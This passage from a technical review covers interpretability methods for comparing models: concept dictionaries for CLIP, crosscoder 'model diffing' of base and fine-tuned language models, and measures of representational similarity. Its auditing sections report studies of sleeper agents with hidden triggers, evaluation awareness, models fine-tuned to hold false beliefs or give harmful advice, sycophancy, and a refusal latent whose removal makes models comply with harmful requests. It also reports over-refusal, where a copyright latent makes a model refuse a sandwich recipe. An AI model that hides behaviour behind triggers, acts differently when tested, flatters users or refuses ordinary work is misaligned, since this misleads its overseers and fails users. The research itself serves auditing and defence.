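Adaptation can form new links in CLIP by changing the text representations of the classes, without changing how CLIP represents a picture. Suppose a flower has strengths of 0.6 for "round petals" and 0.8 for "yellow". If class A's text representation is (1, 0) and class B's is (0, 1), their scores are 0.6 and 0.8, and CLIP chooses B. If adaptation changes A's text representation to (0.6, 0.8), A's score rises to 1 and CLIP chooses A.

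The overlap in latents supports this explanation but doesn't establish it. The comparison counts the patches in which a latent's strength exceeds a threshold, so a latent that becomes ten times stronger in the same patches counts as unchanged. An autoencoder trained on CLIP also has no latent for a concept that only the adapted model has. To address this second problem, the team trained another autoencoder on a model adapted to ImageNet and got consistent results. But that adaptation raised accuracy by only about four points, so there may have been few new concepts to find. A more direct test would pair the original image network with the adapted text network, and the adapted image network with the original text network, to see which pairing keeps the accuracy gain.

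For cars, accuracy on the untrained classes fell by almost six points, although nearly all the top latents stayed the same. If new links can improve a model's answers, they can also make them worse. A list of shared concepts would look much the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to show that a model is safe to reuse.

### Class descriptions after prompt learning

Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, studied the text side of these links using CoOp, an adaptation method that trains only the text prompt. CoOp does not change the image network, so a picture's representation is the same before and after training, and any gain in accuracy must come from the class descriptions.

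The team expressed each class's text representation as a weighted sum of words from a fixed list of 10,000. On average over 11 datasets, 1.6 of a class's ten highest-weighted words remained in the top ten after training, and 6.8 had fallen below rank 100. For a satellite class called "annual crop land", "farmland" and "crops" fell out of the top ten, and "defend" and "baseman" entered it.

A large change on the text side fits Lim and colleagues' explanation, but these words are a poor guide to what the prompts learned. Many words in the list have similar representations, so a small change in the class description can replace one word with another. The reconstruction used about 450 words per class, and the team didn't test how much the top ten contribute by themselves or whether changing any of the words' weights would change CLIP's predictions.

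### When fine-tuning changes the weights

Lim and colleagues chose prompt-based adaptation partly because frozen weights let them use one dictionary for both models. They left full fine-tuning to future work. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, have since applied a dictionary trained on the original CLIP to versions whose image network had been free to change. They measured CKA with the original, the share of variance the dictionary failed to explain, and the share of the original latents that remained active:

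| Model | CKA | Unexplained variance | Latents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the dictionary's reconstruction was worse than a vector of zeros, so PatchSAE's finding that concepts stay largely the same does not seem to extend to this kind of training.

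The evidence doesn't establish Morelli and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning erased about 80% of the concepts. When a dictionary fits this badly, its latents may no longer represent the same concepts, and a concept whose direction has moved would count as lost. A simple rotation can't fully explain the result, because rotation doesn't affect CKA, which still fell to 0.40. Training a new dictionary on the fine-tuned model and matching its concepts with RSVC would help show how many survived.

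The last row also shows that many latents can change while a similarity score stays high. The penalty kept the final image representations close to the originals, with a CKA of 1.00 to two decimal places, but a third of the active latents changed. These may have been weak latents with little effect on the answers, which a replacement test could check.

Another solution is to train one dictionary on both models from the start, as crosscoders do for language models. *SPARC* (2025) describes an earlier method for image models, universal sparse autoencoders. At each training step, the method picks one model at random, converts its activations into shared latents, and uses these to reconstruct the activations of all the models. *SPARC* warns that the random choice can make training unstable and concept learning uneven. It proposes a different way to train shared latents, so that each stands for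 the same concept in models such as CLIP and DINO, and in text.

### Images, dictionaries and human judgement

All these comparisons depend on which images the analyst chooses, and each method limits that choice differently. RSVC looks at one class at a time, so it may miss a concept that matters only for telling two classes apart. RDX stores a distance for every pair of images and has been used on up to about 5,000 images at once. PatchSAE learned its latents from ImageNet, which may cover satellite images poorly, so some of the change it found in those images could reflect a lack of suitable latents.

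Random variation in training can also cause a mismatch between two models' concepts. When Kondapaneni and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO model on birds twice with different seeds, RSVC gave an average concept similarity of 0.89. Two models with different pretraining, DINO and MAE, scored 0.80. Random variation could therefore account for more than half of the gap between 0.80 and a perfect score. An analyst comparing a source and a target model needs a similar baseline, such as a second target model trained with another seed.

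A count of "missing" concepts also depends partly on the number of concepts set per class, since increasing it from 10 to 20 disproportionately increased the number of dissimilar concepts. For PatchSAE, it would be useful to train the dictionary several times and check whether the overlap in latents stays the same.

Someone also has to decide what the pictures in a grid have in common. The RSVC and RDX papers cite earlier user studies in which concept grids helped people understand a single model, but none of the three main papers reports a study of people using its method to compare two. The RSVC team asked GPT-4o to describe pairs of image collages, one showing the true concept and the other showing the patches on which the prediction was too high. GPT-4o's descriptions resembled the team's own, and it judged that the two collages differed in meaning in all six published pairs.

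Those six answers are weak evidence of accuracy, because the prompt asked for differences and the published test included no pairs from a concept that both models share. GPT-4o might have found a difference in those pairs too. The RDX researchers used GPT-4o to describe the maples because most people can't tell the species apart, but that also makes its descriptions hard for most people to verify. The altered digit and bird models would allow a better test. Participants could view grids from pairs of models with a known difference and from pairs that differ only in their random seed, then say what had changed, if anything.

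## Finding what fine-tuning changed in a language model

A dictionary trained only on the source model has no latent for a concept that fine-tuning added, which limited what PatchSAE could reveal about CLIP. Researchers who study language models have therefore trained single dictionaries on both the source and target models. They call such comparisons model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines differ between two versions of a program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) credits a team at OpenAI with first setting out the problem in 2018. The team hoped that safety reviewers could concentrate on what had changed since the last model in use.

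A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a representation at every token, and the model uses the last layer's representation to compute a probability for each possible next token. Developers usually train a base model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it into a chat model that answers users. The base model is the source, and the chat model is the target.

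### One set of latents with two decoders

Lindsey and colleagues work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their crosscoder takes the representations hₛ and hₜ that the source and target models produce for the same token at the same layer. An encoder combines them into one list of strengths:

z = ReLU(Eₛhₛ + Eₜhₜ + b).

Eₛ and Eₜ are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Latent i has a single strength zᵢ but two directions, sᵢ for the source model and tᵢ for the target model. Two decoders use these directions to rebuild the representations (each also adds a constant):

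ĥₛ = Σ zᵢsᵢ and ĥₜ = Σ zᵢtᵢ.

Training minimises

‖hₛ − ĥₛ‖² + ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖sᵢ‖ + ‖tᵢ‖).

Here the penalty grows with the lengths of the directions, so training can adjust those lengths freely, and the lengths become informative. If a latent does not help rebuild the source representation, training shortens sᵢ to lower the penalty.

To label a latent, the analyst calculates ‖tᵢ‖/(‖sᵢ‖ + ‖tᵢ‖). A ratio near 1 indicates a latent specific to the target model, a ratio near 0.5 indicates a shared latent, and a ratio near 0 indicates one specific to the source model. For example, if the lengths are 1.0 in the target model and 0.05 in the source model, the ratio is 1.0/1.05 ≈ 0.95, so the latent looks specific to the target model. When its strength is 4, it adds a vector of length 4 to the target reconstruction and one of length 0.2 to the source reconstruction.

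Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear clusters, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Almost all the shared latents had similar directions in both models. For a few thousand, though, the two directions were weakly or even negatively correlated, and the team suspects that in these cases Claude 3 Sonnet uses a concept from the base model in a new way.

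Some latents specific to the base model represented conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But the team chose its examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents. It also did not report whether changing any of them changes Claude's answers. In a follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific latents tend to be active on many inputs and respond to several unrelated patterns.

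### How the sparsity penalty creates false differences

Some of these latents may not be specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the penalty can make a shared concept look new.

The first, complete shrinkage, happens when a concept is weaker in the source model. Suppose it contributes 1.0 to the target representation and 0.3 to the source representation, along the same direction, and λ is 0.8. If the crosscoder reconstructs an amount c of the source contribution, that part of the loss is

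(0.3 − c)² + 0.8c.

The source model's loss is lowest at c = 0, because any increase in c adds more penalty than it removes in reconstruction error. The target model's loss is (1 − c)² + 0.8c, which is lowest at c = 0.6. The source direction therefore shrinks to zero and the ratio is 1, even though the concept is almost a third as strong in the source model as in the target model.

The second, latent decoupling, can happen even when the concept is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 adds 2λ to the loss. A target-only latent and a source-only latent with the same directions add λ each, so the loss does not favour the shared latent. The crosscoder may therefore learn the separate pair, which makes it look as if fine-tuning removed one concept and added another when nothing changed. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine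 similarity of 1 between the two directions.

Their check, latent scaling, tests whether an apparently target-only latent is also present in the source model. It finds the multiple of the latent's target direction that best fits the part of the source representation the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. It does the same for the target model, leaving the latent's own contribution in the remainder, and divides the first multiple by the second. In the shrinkage example, this ratio is 0.3/1.0 = 0.3. A similar ratio, calculated from the part the crosscoder did reconstruct, detects decoupling. The team accepts a latent as specific to the target model only if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

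They also changed how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. Their version, BatchTopK, has no penalty on length. It keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text, 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. One shared latent counts once toward this limit, while two separate latents count twice, so training now favors sharing.

### What chat training added to Gemma

Minder and colleagues compared both versions of the crosscoder on the base and chat models of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the latent-scaling test. BatchTopK labelled fewer, and most of those passed. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the most extreme length ratios, more passed than in the original set, whatever threshold the team chose.

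The team then used 512 conversations to test whether these latents affect what the model writes. It ran the base model up to the middle layer, added selected latents to its representation, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. It measured how much of the difference remained using the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's.

The half of the BatchTopK latents with the most extreme length ratios removed 50% of the divergence over nine tokens near the start of the reply, while the other half removed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the half with the less extreme ratios removed more. The length ratio therefore became useful for identifying the latents that matter only after the correction.

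Even using all the crosscoder's latents removed only 59% of the divergence over full replies, compared with 78% in the early tokens. Over full replies, the part of the chat representation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference than the part it reconstructed.

Many of the BatchTopK latents had recognisable meanings, such as requests for dangerous instructions, false statements by the user, or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The team also built a hybrid that used the chat model's whole representation at these markers and the base model's everywhere else. It was at least as close to the chat model as a hybrid made by adding the more specific half of the latents. An analyst can run this simpler test without a crosscoder, but it doesn't identify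 any concepts.

A latent that passes all these tests may still represent a concept the model had before chat training. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from one that became active on different inputs. Identifying latents as specific to the chat model therefore does not establish how much of that model's behaviour comes from reusing existing features.

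Another option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on hₜ − hₛ, so anything identical in the two models cancels out before training. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), a post on the same Gemma project, reports that this method found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did.

### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Chat training changes a model's behaviour in many ways, while narrow fine-tuning teaches one subject or habit. The change that narrow fine-tuning makes to the representations can be small and rare even when its effect on behaviour is large. If a representation has a length of 10 and fine-tuning shifts it by 0.5 on a few inputs, describing the shift perfectly removes at most 0.25 from the squared error on those inputs. Improving the description of common concepts by 1% of the squared length removes 1 from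 the squared error on every input in each model. A crosscoder with a limited number of active latents will therefore use most of them for what the models share.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made three changes to BatchTopK training to counter this. They set aside 20% of the latents for shared concepts and reserved the other 80% for differences, with a separate limit on how many of each can be active. They also added a term to the loss that makes the reserved latents predict the difference between the models:

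‖(hₜ − hₛ) − Σ zᵢ(tᵢ − sᵢ)‖²,

where the sum includes only the reserved latents. Shared latents can't reduce this term, so they can't absorb the effect of fine-tuning.

The third change was to the training text. The team collected the source model's replies to 100,000 general prompts and the target model's replies to another 100,000, then ran both models on all of these texts. The target model's replies are more likely to contain traces of what it learned, even when the prompts are on unrelated subjects. They did not test the three changes separately, so it is unclear how much each one helps. The new loss term has a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

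The researchers tested the method on ten models with known peculiarities, built on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters:

- Two models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for cakes.
- One played a guessing game in which it had to hide the word "gold".
- One had come to prefer cats after training on number sequences.
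- Six had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, and had begun to give harmful answers on other subjects too.

For each model, the team took the three reserved latents with the most extreme length ratios. They read the texts that activated each latent most, and steered the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of the latent's direction as the model generated text. A method succeeded on a model if at least one latent passed both checks. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, an earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and BatchTopK with 400 active latents on four. For BatchTopK with 200 active latents, the paper reports four successes in one place and five in another.

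Steering the original model towards the cake latent made it endorse the false baking temperature, which it otherwise rejected. For the models trained on bad advice, adding the main latent's direction to the original model produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced them. The subtraction is better evidence of what fine-tuning did, because it should reduce harmful answers only if the fine-tuned model uses that direction. Adding a direction strongly enough may produce harmful answers even if the fine-tuned model never uses it. The reduction was smaller than the increase, so other parts of the representation may also contribute.

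A second latent in these models controlled refusals. Adding it made the models refuse ordinary questions, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful requests. The evidence for the cat model was weaker because steering had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data when it was available, but an outside auditor might not have that data. The team repeated two of its comparisons without it and found latents with much the same effects. This is encouraging, but most of the ten comparisons have not been tested this way.

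Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, but this figure is the share of models on which the method found nothing useful, which is normally called a miss rate. They tested for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. All the ratios were between 0.492 and 0.506, so no latent stood out. This is an easy test, because identical models represent every text identically and leave the crosscoder no difference to describe. A harder test would compare two copies fine-tuned on the same ordinary data with different random seeds.

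### Subtracting activations on unrelated text

Finding the subject of narrow fine-tuning may not require a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran the source and target models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the source model's middle-layer representation from the target model's and averaged the differences across the texts.

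Averaging the differences between the two models over many texts removes most of the variation specific to individual texts. If each difference is a constant vector plus random variation that is independent between texts, averaging over 10,000 texts makes the variation 100 times smaller and leaves the constant vector unchanged.

The team translated the average difference into words with Patchscope. They gave the model a prompt that leads it to repeat words, replaced the representation at the last token with the average difference, and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. For the model that preferred cats, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Depending on the type of model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. Steering the models with the average difference also made them write text resembling the fine-tuning data.

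To measure how useful this was, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The agent could also put a limited number of questions to the source and target models. Another language model, which knew the answer, graded its report from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required the broad subject, and higher grades required details:

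| Information given to the agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method was therefore good at finding the subject of the training documents but usually did not reveal the details. Knowing that a model was trained on documents about baking is much less useful to an auditor than knowing which of its beliefs about baking are false.

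The team also tested whether the models use the average difference. At every token, it replaced the target representation's component along the direction of this difference with the source representation's component. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), the target representation is (5, 3) and the source representation is (1, 2), the result is (1, 3). All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting unrelated text, as expected if the constant shift is a form of overfitting. The result for the third was unclear, because replacing other directions disrupted it about as much.

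A model may learn a constant shift because all its training examples have the same subject. A bias towards baking lowers the loss on every document about cakes, so nothing in training limits it to relevant text. When the team added one unrelated document to the fine-tuning data for every ten on the subject, the traces became much weaker. With equal numbers of related and unrelated documents, no agent averaged more than 2.

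The researchers therefore doubt that such test models resemble ordinary fine-tuned models. Chat training left little or no trace their method could detect, and training on a broader domain left weaker traces than narrow training did. They also compared a base model with a chat model that had then learned a false fact. The agent identified the false fact about as well as before, even though the difference between the models now included all of the chat training. The narrow training had left a much stronger trace than the far broader chat training before it.

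These doubts also apply to Delta-Crosscoder, whose ten test models come from the same four families. When Kassem and colleagues compared it with activation differences, an automated grader gave both methods similar scores on the false facts and the bad advice and perfect scores on the guessing game, but scored activation differences higher on the model that preferred cats. For activation differences, they used the best published score for each task rather than retesting the method under the same conditions. Delta-Crosscoder does not need an agent that questions the model, but unlike activation differences, it has to be trained.

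Methods that use only the models' outputs are also strong competitors. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for every possible next token and finds traces of fine-tuning in small changes to these scores, even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a language model asked to describe behavioural differences did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and its descriptions were typically more abstract.

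### Models with different architectures

When a developer replaces one model with another, the two may not share a source model. A crosscoder can compare models whose representations have different sizes because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match up the corresponding pieces of text.

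The dedicated feature crosscoder divides the latents into a shared group and a group for each model. A latent reserved for Llama can't read from Qwen's representation or help to rebuild it, so its direction in Qwen always has length zero. The ratio of lengths is therefore no longer evidence that the models differ. Even two identical models would have latents in the reserved groups, since those latents can still help to rebuild their own model's representation.

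In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them specific to each model, this design found more of the model-specific concepts than two other crosscoders did, especially when the dictionary was small, but it generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because an auditor can test and discard a false positive but can't investigate a difference that the method missed.

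To test whether the shared latents link the two models, they started with a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, which they had found without the crosscoder. They identified the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged those latents' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's representation made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way. The original direction's highest cosine similarity with any crosscoder latent was 0.38, so it was not simply one of those latents. The test supports the matching of shared latents but doesn't show that the latents reserved for one model are specific to it.

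To test whether a latent was exclusive to one model, the researchers fitted a separate linear map from that model's representations to the other's. They steered the first model with the latent's direction and the second with the mapped version, then asked Claude Opus 4.1 how similar the effects were. If the effects were completely different, the latent received the highest exclusivity score, 5. A high score could also mean that the map translated the direction badly, or that the second model represents the concept in a way no linear map can capture. The researchers therefore claim only that the representation is exclusive to one model, not the concept.

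In Qwen, the method found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Other latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. In Llama, a latent controlled claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, steering with each of the two main latents had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. Of these latents, a standard crosscoder found only the Communist Party one, in a version less exclusive to Qwen.

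The DeepSeek model had a similar Communist Party latent, but its name indicates that it is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is not an independent replication. GPT-OSS-20B had one latent that made it claim to be ChatGPT and another that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Adding the copyright latent's direction made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work.

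The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find unexpected differences, because the researchers did not know about this one beforehand. They had looked for the political differences based on earlier work. Most of the other reserved latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method to screen for candidates and then testing each one.

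The method's results also vary with the random seed. The main Communist Party latent appeared in all three training runs, while the American one and the more specific Chinese ones each appeared in two. The method may also be less suited to studying fine-tuning, because in preliminary tests on base and fine-tuned models it produced "mirror features", a problem that also occurred in earlier crosscoder studies.

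### Audits and negative results

At least one developer has used model diffing in its own audit before releasing a model. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used it in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report that accompanied the model, to track how signs of evaluation awareness emerged during training. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, which could make its behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Anthropic was looking for a known concern at successive stages of training, which is easier than searching for an unknown one.

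Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest that model diffing might have caught the April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. They could not test this because they did not have the two versions to compare. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* presents their method as a way to find behavioural differences in new models.

Finding no difference means only that the method detected none in the chosen layer and texts. A real change can still escape detection, as the experiment with mixed training data shows. When the data included an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. One of the three models had also learned the false facts less well, but the other two were much less affected. They had acquired false beliefs that activation differences no longer clearly revealed.

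The choice of text matters most when a behaviour depends on a trigger. If none of an auditor's texts contains the trigger, the source and target models may represent all of them in nearly the same way. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase or situation occurs. They fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder that had been trained on the source model and tracked how each latent changed.

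A crosscoder can also miss a change that appears in the texts if the change lies in the part of the representation it fails to reconstruct. In Gemma, this part accounted for much of the difference in behaviour over full replies.

To make a negative result more informative, the auditor can plant known changes in copies of the target model and check how many the method finds. The data used to train these copies should include plenty of unrelated text, so that the changes are not unrealistically easy to detect. If the method finds 18 of 20 planted changes and nothing in the original target model, a change of the same kind and size is probably absent. The result is much weaker evidence against changes unlike the planted ones.

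## When similar representations mean similar behaviour

Finding that a source and a target model have similar representations is reassuring only if such models also behave alike. Representational similarity is how alike two models' internal activations are, and functional similarity is how alike their outputs are. Both depend on the inputs used for the comparison, and a high value of one does not guarantee a high value of the other.

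### A small feature that decides the answer

The four webcam pictures used earlier to explain CKA also show how it can fail. Feature a = (1, 1, −1, −1) separates bikes from phones, and b = (1, −1, 1, −1) separates light backgrounds from dark ones. Suppose the source layer contains only a, while the target layer contains a and b scaled by 0.1. CKA between the two layers is 1/√(1 + 0.1⁴) ≈ 0.99995.

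The source model labels a picture "bike" when a is positive, so it gets all four right. The target model's last layer multiplies the shrunken feature by 20 and adds the result to a. The four pictures then score 3, −1, 1 and −3, so the target model labels the bike on a dark background "phone" and the phone on a light background "bike". It gets half the pictures wrong, although its representation looks almost identical to the source model's.

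CKA misses the difference because it weights each direction in a representation by the square of its variance. The shrunken b has a hundredth of the variance of a, so it counts for a ten-thousandth as much. Procrustes distance, the mismatch left after the best rotation, depends on the variance itself and is about 0.01 here, on a scale from 0 to 2. That is easier to notice than CKA's shortfall of 0.00005, but an analyst might still dismiss it.

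A feature that none of the comparison images activate does not affect any similarity score. Suppose the target model has another neuron that responds only to a certain sticker and overrides the label when the sticker is present. If none of the images shows the sticker, the neuron's activation is zero on all of them, and every similarity score is the same as it would be without the neuron. Comparing the models' outputs on these images would not reveal the neuron either. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* adds that two models may agree on a set of inputs only because those inputs are easy to classify, and disagree on less familiar ones.

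### How well the scores track behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed judging similarity measures by how well they track differences in behaviour. They ranked representations by each measure and by what the models could do, then correlated the rankings. In one set of tests they deleted important directions from a representation, and in another they compared models that differed in accuracy on out-of-distribution data. CKA and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) often did poorly, while Procrustes distance did well throughout. The team suggests that CKA tracks out-of-distribution errors badly because it is not sensitive enough to moderate differences.

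CKA can also fall when behaviour stays the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues changed CKA scores with almost no effect on the models' behaviour. A few extreme outliers can be enough to lower the score. Suppose a layer has one neuron, with an activation of 1 for each of 500 pictures of bikes and −1 for each of 500 pictures of phones. A second model is identical except that one bike picture has an activation of 101. CKA between the two is only 0.11, although both models label every picture correctly.

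One remedy is to compare the order of distances instead of their sizes. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, define a triplet similarity index. Each triplet consists of an anchor image and two others, and two models agree on it if they place the same image nearer to the anchor. The index is the share of all triplets on which the models agree, so a score of 0.8 means they agree on 80% of them. Unrelated representations score about 0.5 as long as ties are rare. If one image in a set of 1,000 becomes an outlier, the index can change by at most 0.003, because only 0.3% of the triplets include that image.

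This robustness is a drawback for anyone looking for rare failures, because the one picture with a strange representation may be the one with the sticker. An ordinal score can also miss small features. Real pictures vary in many ways at once, so a feature a tenth the size of the others would seldom change which of two pictures is nearer to a third.

Another family of scores counts how many of an image's k nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Stretching all the distances without changing their order can lower CKA but doesn't change the neighbours. However, the score depends on how many images the analyst uses. With more images and the same k, the nearest neighbours are closer to the image, so the score measures agreement at a finer scale.

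*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of the drop in neighbour overlap on larger image sets to this effect. In its tests, overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours, k, grew in proportion to the number of images. An analyst who uses ten neighbours for Ma and colleagues' 795 webcam pictures should therefore use about 35 for their 2,817 shop photographs.

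Shi and colleagues also examined a dispute about whether models' representations become more alike as the models get larger. An earlier study had corrected CKA for chance agreement and found that most of the trend disappeared. Shi and colleagues found that such a correction changed the trend on the LLaMA-1 language models from 0.68 to −0.85. But the earlier study had used the highest score over all pairs of layers, and how high this maximum gets by chance differs between models. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the correction did not change the trend's direction. So the dispute was at least partly about how to calculate the score.

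### No common threshold

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, used recordings from monkeys' brains to look for a score above which two representations count as similar. They started with random data and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to a recording. Along the way, they tested whether a simple classifier could read information about the task from the artificial data, such as whether the monkey had to attend to colour or motion.

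For one recording, the artificial data held most of this information once the score reached a threshold, which ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the measure. Procrustes distance, rescaled as a similarity score, had to exceed about 0.5 for that recording and 0.8 for a second. On the second recording, the data optimised for CKA never matched the recording's task information, even with scores close to 1. As in the four-picture example, CKA rose as soon as the artificial data captured the directions with the most variance, and the data captured the other directions only very late. The researchers saw nearly the same pattern in random data with matching variances, so it is a property of CKA rather than of monkeys' brains.

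Two studies may also calculate CKA differently. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined code from five research projects and found 12 variants. The variants differ in how they compare pairs of images, how they correct for small samples and how they express the result. They gave widely different scores on the same pair of datasets.

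One variant of CKA converts the score to an angle, so a CKA of 0.71 becomes 45 degrees, which is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. An analyst can reverse that conversion, but no simple formula converts between some of the other variants. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without the code that produced it.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Two recent theoretical papers reach different but compatible conclusions about what similar representations imply, because they use different definitions of representational and functional similarity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that two networks can have the same representation and different functions, or the same function and different representations. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational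 similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity.

Braun and colleagues study a network with two layers of weights and no activation function. For an input x, its representation is W₁x and its output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the representation but not the output. For example, Q can shrink b to a tenth of its size while Q⁻¹ multiplies the output weight on b by ten. CKA between the two networks' representations of the four pictures is then only 0.71, even though their outputs are identical for every input.

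Two networks can also have the same representation but behave differently. If both represent each picture as (a, b), but one outputs a and the other outputs b, their CKA is 1 even though they disagree on two of the four pictures.

Networks with activation functions can also change their internal representations without changing their predictions. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then altered its activations for 1,024 training images so that a plot of them resembled a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted label stayed the same for every training image.

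This freedom shrinks if the network has to keep working when small random errors disturb its weights. With the errors scaled suitably, the expected loss increases with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains all the training inputs. The first term adds up the squared activations and the second adds up the squared output weights. Over the four pictures, feature b at full size with an output weight of 1 contributes 4 + 1 = 5. At a tenth of the size with a weight of 10, it contributes 0.04 + 100 = 100.04. A network that relies on a tiny feature is therefore much more easily upset by changes to its weights.

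Braun and colleagues prove that all networks that minimise this sum for a given task arrange the training inputs in the same way, apart from rotations and reflections. A difference in arrangement between two such networks therefore reflects a difference in what they learned to do. Requiring a network to tolerate noisy inputs, or to do well on new data, does not make the arrangement unique in this way.

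Ordinary training may favour robust networks, since many methods keep weights small. Braun and colleagues took eight networks that classify digits, each trained from small initial weights, and rewrote them in four ways without changing their function. Three of the four made the networks more sensitive to errors in the weights. But their proof covers only linear networks, and they warn against assuming that representation and function match in any particular network.

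Almudévar and Ortega define similarity by what a chosen family of readouts can recover. Two representations are representationally similar if a permitted map can turn each into the other without loss. They are functionally similar for a task if both contain the same usable information about the answer.

Sufficiency holds because if a map s turns the first representation Z₁ exactly into the second, Z₂, then h(s(Z₁)) = h(Z₂) for every input, so any readout h that works on Z₂ also works on Z₁ after applying s. The combined readout must also belong to the permitted family. The converse fails because two representations can both contain the answer and differ in everything else.

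Under Almudévar and Ortega's definition, the networks that output a and b from the same representation are functionally similar, because either could produce the other's answers with a new last layer. This definition suits an engineer who plans to train a new last layer on the target model's features. Braun and colleagues instead compare the answers the networks actually give, which suits an engineer who will deploy the target model as it is.

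Similarity also depends on which maps between representations are allowed. (a, b) and (a, 0.1b) are perfectly similar if the maps can stretch each direction separately, but not if they can only rotate the whole representation and rescale it uniformly. Almudévar and Ortega found that CKA closely tracked their score for the second family of maps, with an R² of 0.937 in simple fully connected networks. A moderate CKA may therefore mean only that the target model has stretched features the source model already had.

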